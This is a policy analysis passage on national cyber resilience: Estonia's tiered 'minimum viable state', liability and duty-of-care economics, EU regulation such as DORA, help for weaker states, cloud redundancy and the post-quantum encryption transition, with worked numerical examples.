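Estonia has planned for national cyberattacks since it suffered one in 2007. Raieste and colleagues aim to make attacks "non-decisive", so that even a successful intruder can't paralyse the country. They start by choosing the few functions that must never stop, which they call the minimum viable state, and sort the rest into two lower tiers.

| Tier | Examples | How long the country can manage without it | What the state demands |
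|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population registers, control of the power grid and water, emergency lines, settlement between banks | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, most of large banks' business | Hours to days | Audits required by law and published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small firms, local councils' back offices | Varies | Basic precautions, enforced through state purchasing, insurance and consumer law |

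A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system, and if no reduced version would do. Political importance isn't enough. The benefit portals that British officials took offline would belong in the middle tier.

Raieste and colleagues would cap the list of functions with fallbacks in law, because ministers will want their own services included. They say an untested fallback is only "a hope", and a longer list means each fallback is tested less often. A government with the staff to rehearse 12 fallbacks a year could practise each one annually if the list had 12 functions, but only every five years if it had 60. By then, many of the people who took part will have left.

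For every top-tier function, the government would keep a register of its dependencies, listing who supplies each one, where the supplier is based and what the replacement would be. The government could run the function itself, regulate a domestic company that provides it, share a service with allies under a treaty, or buy the service under a contract that lets it inspect the supplier and end the arrangement.

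That register would probably have missed M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting program that spread NotPetya, because tax filing is in the second tier. Raieste and colleagues separately propose a live map of all the country's digital systems and their suppliers. Such a map might have shown that most Ukrainian businesses got updates from one small firm, but only if it included software that private companies chose for themselves.

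The best evidence for the approach comes from Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people. In 2017 its government suspended the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. Public services kept working because Estonians had other ways to prove who they were online. But officials could schedule this precaution and faced no attacker, and the account comes partly from officials responsible for the system.

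The rest of the plan is a proposal. On a web page with the same title as the paper, the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs offers it as a contribution to debate. The paper's first author works for Nortal, which builds digital systems for governments and would gain if other countries followed the advice.

### Does a hardened centre become a new target?

Raieste and colleagues also want the state to build a "trust backbone", a small set of heavily protected services for identity, signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit and hosting. Ministries and banks would use these instead of building their own. They concede that the backbone would be the country's most attractive target, and they propose spending more to defend it instead of spreading trust across more services.

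Spending alone doesn't determine whether merging login systems makes them safer. If 100 separate systems are each worth 1 to an attacker and each protected by 1 unit of spending, merging them puts 100 units of protection around a prize of 100, so the ratio is unchanged. Merging helps if skill is scarcer than money, because a country with 20 first-rate specialists can't spread them over 100 systems. But one successful attack would then compromise everything at once.

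Raieste and colleagues address this by requiring that no single compromise disable more than one layer of the backbone. Separate services would sign documents and issue identities, each register would hold only the records it needs, and the most important registers would also be kept at a second site, possibly in a friendly country. The war in the Gulf supports keeping copies abroad, since these protected Amazon's customers when copies in the next zone did not. Even so, in *Small State, Digital Giant*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Huismans, Lucas and colleagues cite Estonia as a reminder that relying on digital systems creates new vulnerabilities.

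Some damage spreads through rumour, without a network. Raieste and colleagues propose that public bodies disclose serious incidents within 24 hours and that each ministry advertise one official channel before anyone needs it. Such a channel would have made it easier to check the forged Israeli threat to Pakistan in 2016. Taiwan's ministries aim to answer a false rumour within about an hour, but reply speed measures only effort, not how many people believed the reply.

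### Why a duty of care works where full liability fails

Owners of weak points often neglect them because others bear the loss. Varian showed why the simplest way of making owners pay for the damage fails for weakest-link goods. In the earlier example of two states sharing a payment system worth 100 to each, the poor state, whose effort costs 25 a unit, stops at 75% reliability, while 85% would be best for the two together.

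Strict liability makes a party pay for harm however careful it was, so the state that receives the compensation has no reason to make any effort. Under the minimum rule the system then fails, because both states need to make an effort. Strict liability can work under the sum rule, because only the party with the lowest costs needs to do anything.

A negligence rule, which charges only those who fall below a set level of care, avoids this. Suppose the level is 85%, and the rich state meets it. The poor state can then stay at 75% or comply:

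- At 75%, it gets 75 from the system on average, pays 25 in compensation and spends 34.7 on effort, which leaves 15.3.
- At 85%, it gets 85, pays no compensation and spends 47.4, which leaves 37.6.

It complies. Neither state does more than the standard requires, because the extra effort would buy nothing.

The poor state had 40.3 before the rule, so it ends up worse off by complying, while the rich state gains. A subsidy achieves the same reliability and leaves both better off. The standard also has to be realistic. If the rich state insisted on its preferred 95%, the poor state would be left with 20.1 if it complied, but 23.0 if it stopped at 87.5% and paid damages. Rules written to suit the strongest members can therefore lead weaker ones to violate them permanently.

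Varian concedes that other stable outcomes remain possible under the negligence rule. The standard of care helps by telling each party what to expect of the others, which the students in the weakest-link experiments couldn't know. His proof also assumes that a court can observe each party's effort and knows the right level. If AI keeps shortening the time it takes to exploit a vulnerability, a standard that was right when lawmakers wrote it may be too low a year later.

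### Europe's two laws

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. They must manage their computer risks, test their defences, report serious incidents, keep a register of their technology suppliers and have a plan for leaving any supplier of an important service. DORA also lets European supervisors directly inspect technology companies they designate as critical to finance. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the largest cloud providers.

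The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and most of it isn't yet in force. Under the timetable lawmakers set in 2024, manufacturers' duty to report flaws that attackers are using began on September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The duties to design products securely and supply security fixes, normally for at least five years, begin on December 11, 2027. Products already on the market are mostly exempt from these later duties, which might otherwise have helped the owners of the supermarket refrigeration controllers whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March 2026.

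Like Varian's rule, both laws set a level of care and penalise those who fall short. Unlike under his rule, regulators can act before anything fails, and the fines don't go to victims. It is too early to know whether either law reduces breaches. DORA is less than two years old, and it applied to every financial firm in the EU at once, so researchers have no unaffected financial firms inside the EU to use as a comparison.

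Raieste and colleagues think that enforcing rules matters more than how they are worded, and that an organisation's own statement that it complies cannot replace an audit. For the most important systems, they want stricter checks than Swift's, which a bank's own auditors can carry out. They would let a regulator temporarily suspend an unsafe service or force a switch to its fallback, much as an aviation authority can ground aircraft. Courts could quickly review the order. Suspension works only if a fallback exists, because shutting down a country's only identity service would cause the outage the regulator was trying to prevent.

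### What standards cost, and who can't pay

Governments write different cybersecurity rules. Wilton Park's *Enhancing international cooperation on cyber regulation* (2026), the record of a meeting held with the British government that March, describes companies tracking several definitions of a reportable "incident", each with its own deadline. The paperwork takes staff time away from security, and some firms end up ticking boxes. Participants proposed a shared menu of requirements for governments to choose from, so that about 80% of the rules would be similar everywhere. They also wanted a proper analysis of what the mismatches cost, so the case for alignment rests mostly on what companies report.

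Paperwork burdens small sellers most. If proving compliance costs €50,000 a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a firm that sells €20 million of software in Europe, but 25% for a firm in Nairobi that sells €200,000. The smaller firm may leave the market even if its software is sound.

Banking illustrates a risk of cutting off weakly protected partners. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks, which handle foreign payments for other banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Tighter rules were only one cause, but banks often find it cheaper to drop a risky partner than to check it. A country cut off in this way poses less danger to others through the formal system, but its people may turn to unregulated channels that no one inspects.

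### Help for weaker members

A duty of care can leave the poorest worse off, so it works better when it comes with money and training. According to the subsidy calculations for neighbouring states, a donor may have to keep paying. It is harder to tell whether the payments achieve anything.

Counting the officials who attended a course doesn't show whether the training prevents breaches, and breach counts are hard to interpret too. Suppose a donor trains staff at 20 ministries chosen at random from 40, and the training cuts each ministry's yearly chance of a serious breach from 20% to 10%. On average, two trained ministries and four untrained ones would be breached in a year. But with numbers this small, the trained group would have at least as many breaches as the untrained group about a quarter of the time. Trained staff also notice intrusions that others miss, so a successful programme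 could appear to increase breaches. To measure the effect reliably, a donor would need hundreds of organisations, several years and independent testers who try to break in.

Costa Rica's recovery from the 2022 ransomware attacks also doesn't show how much foreign help speeds recovery, since the experts arrived after the damage and nobody can observe how long the country would have taken alone. The clearest measured gain came from a commercial service, in which hosting companies installed updates for their customers. These companies dealt with the PHP flaw of October 2026 far faster than website owners who had to install updates themselves. The two groups of owners probably differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. It suggests that weak organisations gain more when somebody does a task for them than when somebody explains it to them.

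Raieste and colleagues propose that governments set up one national response team that every ministry can call at any hour. Allies would share the rarest skills, such as testing new AI systems for misuse, and a reserve of trained volunteers would add people in a crisis. This is cheaper than giving each ministry its own experts, though a single team can't help every ministry at once if many are breached on the same day.

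This kind of help makes the recipient dependent on the helper. Raieste and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier can withdraw, slow down or reprice a service, often when a state most needs it. For countries without their own advanced AI, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) favours cooperation over alignment with one superpower. These countries could negotiate as a bloc with AI companies, which want their trust as customers, and form cross-border rapid-response teams. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies. These measures would not give the countries their own model, but a supplier would have more to lose by cutting one of them off.

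Wider access to defensive AI also raises the risk of misuse, because a tool that finds software flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are fronts for criminals. If vetting rejects 95% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants, 5 fronts get in and 495 honest organisations are kept out. Many of those 495 would probably be from countries where company records are poor and few people can vouch for an applicant. Looser checks would admit more of them, but also more criminals. The company offering the model can reduce this trade-off by running the scans itself and sending the results to the software's owner, so that a clinic or ministry never has access to the tool.

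### Spreading dependence over more providers

The best evidence that alternatives limit harm comes from the NotPetya cyberattack, which did no measurable damage to customers of infected firms who had enough other suppliers. But a manufacturer can book a different shipping line much more easily than a bank can move its records to a different cloud provider, because the bank's programs were built for the first provider and its staff know how to use it.

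A bank has little incentive to pay for a backup cloud provider. Suppose a long cloud outage has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the bank $20 million, an expected annual loss of $400,000. Keeping a second provider ready costs $1 million a year, so the bank sensibly declines. But if 50 banks use the same cloud, and losing all of them at once would cost the public a further $5 billion, the expected public loss is $100 million a year. That is twice the $50 million a year it would cost to give every bank a backup. Only a regulator, or a customer as large as the state, has reason to require one.

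Duplication also makes leaks more likely. If two independent providers each have a 2% chance a year of a long outage, the chance that both have one in the same year is 0.04%. But if each also has a 2% chance a year of leaking the data it holds, keeping a full copy with both raises the chance of a leak to almost 4%. Whether a hospital should keep a second full copy therefore depends on whether it is more worried about losing its records or exposing them.

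Using a second provider also requires staff who know how to run its system, and a small organisation may end up with two systems that its staff half understand. If all 50 banks choose the same backup, it becomes another hub, and it may lack the capacity to take them all at once when the first provider fails. Raieste and colleagues prefer a few well-defended services built on different technology, and for a small country that seems a better use of scarce specialists than a long list of suppliers.

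### Upgrading everyone's encryption

The effort to replace much of the world's encryption is a test of whether weak and strong organisations can upgrade together. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and it lets a website or document carry a signature proving where it came from. The common methods depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST, the American standards agency, published three replacement standards in August 2024.

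AI made the matter more urgent at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum cryptography standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources.

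On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of unpublished discoveries by AI companies that affect encryption already in use. It called them a "significant threat", but a joint statement with two other American bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, described a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no details, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. NIST said that it still trusts its new standards and will retire the old ones sooner, but Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that it gave no new dates.

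The deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption are already tight. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the most important American federal systems must adopt the new key exchange by the end of 2030 and new signatures by the end of 2031, and that the whole federal transition is to finish by 2035. Britain's targets are January 1, 2031 for top priorities and 2035 for everyone. Past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years after a standard was published. At that pace, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044.

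Kemi Badenoch, leader of Britain's Conservative opposition, called the 2031 target "too long". Whitehouse considers it sufficient but will keep it under review. Rushing can also leave security gaps, which NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, from March 2025, gives as a reason to start early.

### Who moves first and who is late

So far the upgrade to post-quantum encryption has gone fastest where a few companies could make it for everybody. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measures the upgrade at both ends of the connections that pass through it. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) gives the figures for February, and Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* gives the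 latest.

| | Earlier | February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser connections to Cloudflare that use the new key exchange | Under 3% (start of 2024) | Over 60% | 73% |
| Customers' own servers that support it | Under 1% (start of 2025) | About 10% | 18% |

A few browser makers update most people's browsers automatically, but thousands of separate owners have to update the servers. Server support began to climb after the makers of several widely used encryption libraries switched the new method on by default in 2025, which meant owners got it by installing the newer version.

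A message that travels from a browser through Cloudflare to a customer's server is only as private as the less protected of those two connections. If protection on one connection were independent of protection on the other, about 13% of such messages would have the new protection all the way. The true share could be quite different, because busy servers may be more up to date than quiet ones. Whitehouse's reassurance that 70% of British internet traffic already has the protection has the same weakness. He also said that the internal networks of some very large, complex organisations still need work, and compared the task to fixing the Y2K bug.

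Small firms may be better placed than large ones. The NCSC expects many small firms to get the new encryption through their suppliers' routine upgrades, while large organisations with old custom systems will need plans and large budgets. Even in the United States, the government is behind. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) mentions an October report by American government auditors, who found that federal agencies hadn't prepared adequately and, for instance, hadn't fully identified their vulnerable systems.

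Websites that are slow to change will face the first penalty on March 15, 2027, when Chrome starts showing full-page warnings on some of them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says the warnings will appear on sites that rely on certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, if those authorities use a common type of key called P-256. Infobae's *Google Chrome dejará de confiar en estos sitios web* (2026) reports that authorities using P-256 signed 27.5% of the 629 million web certificates issued in November 2026.

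Few sites should lose visitors if their owners pay attention. More than 99% of the affected certificates expire before the deadline, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, so an owner only has to renew with a different kind of certificate authority. The sites at risk are those where someone renews by hand and doesn't know about the change. Certificates will also need renewing about twice as often, because their maximum lifetime falls from 200 days to 100 on the deadline date.

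Google can impose this on the whole web faster than any legislature could, and a site in a poor country gets the same deadline as a bank in London. This is a strong way to raise the minimum standard, but it gives one company a great deal of power. Another change will follow when quantum-resistant certificates arrive, and owners who do everything by hand will have to repeat the work. For now, Google's own certificate service has told customers to use RSA, an older method that a quantum computer could also break.

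Some of the harm from upgrading late doesn't show at first. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. If a clinic sends patient records in 2034 that should stay private for 25 years, and someone can break the old encryption in 2045, those records are exposed 14 years too early. Upgrading in 2035 doesn't protect copies made in 2034. People can change a stolen password but not, as Biometric Update points out, their face or fingerprints. Broken digital signatures would do more harm to other countries, because forged identity documents could pass every check even in countries that had upgraded their own systems but still accepted the old signatures.

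An institution that buys cheap older machines now may also have to replace them early. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports a warning that the parts of a device that check its own software may be impossible to update after purchase. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells encryption management, warns in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organisations short of resources may not move fast enough. His company has a commercial interest in this warning, but the server figures are consistent with it.

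If everyone does upgrade, they will all depend on structured lattices, the family of mathematics behind both standards that Anthropic's research concerns. A practical attack on that mathematics would make systems around the world vulnerable at once. The cryptographers' panel therefore wants NIST to prioritize standards built on different mathematics, and recommends hybrids that combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. The hybrid that Google recommends pairs a lattice method with an older one. This protects against a mistake in the new mathematics until someone can break the older method, but once a large quantum computer exists, only the lattice method will still offer protection.

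The panel also wants owners to be able to replace a cryptographic scheme quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines this ability as changing algorithms while preserving security and keeping operations running. Estonia needed something like it in 2017. Crypto agility requires spare memory and processing power, which the cheapest devices don't have. For systems that owners can't fix at once, the NSA advises isolation and monitoring. That is easier for an office printer than for transport networks, which LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* lists among Britain's most exposed infrastructure. Railway signals have to communicate with trains and control rooms, so operators can restrict and monitor those connections but can't cut them.
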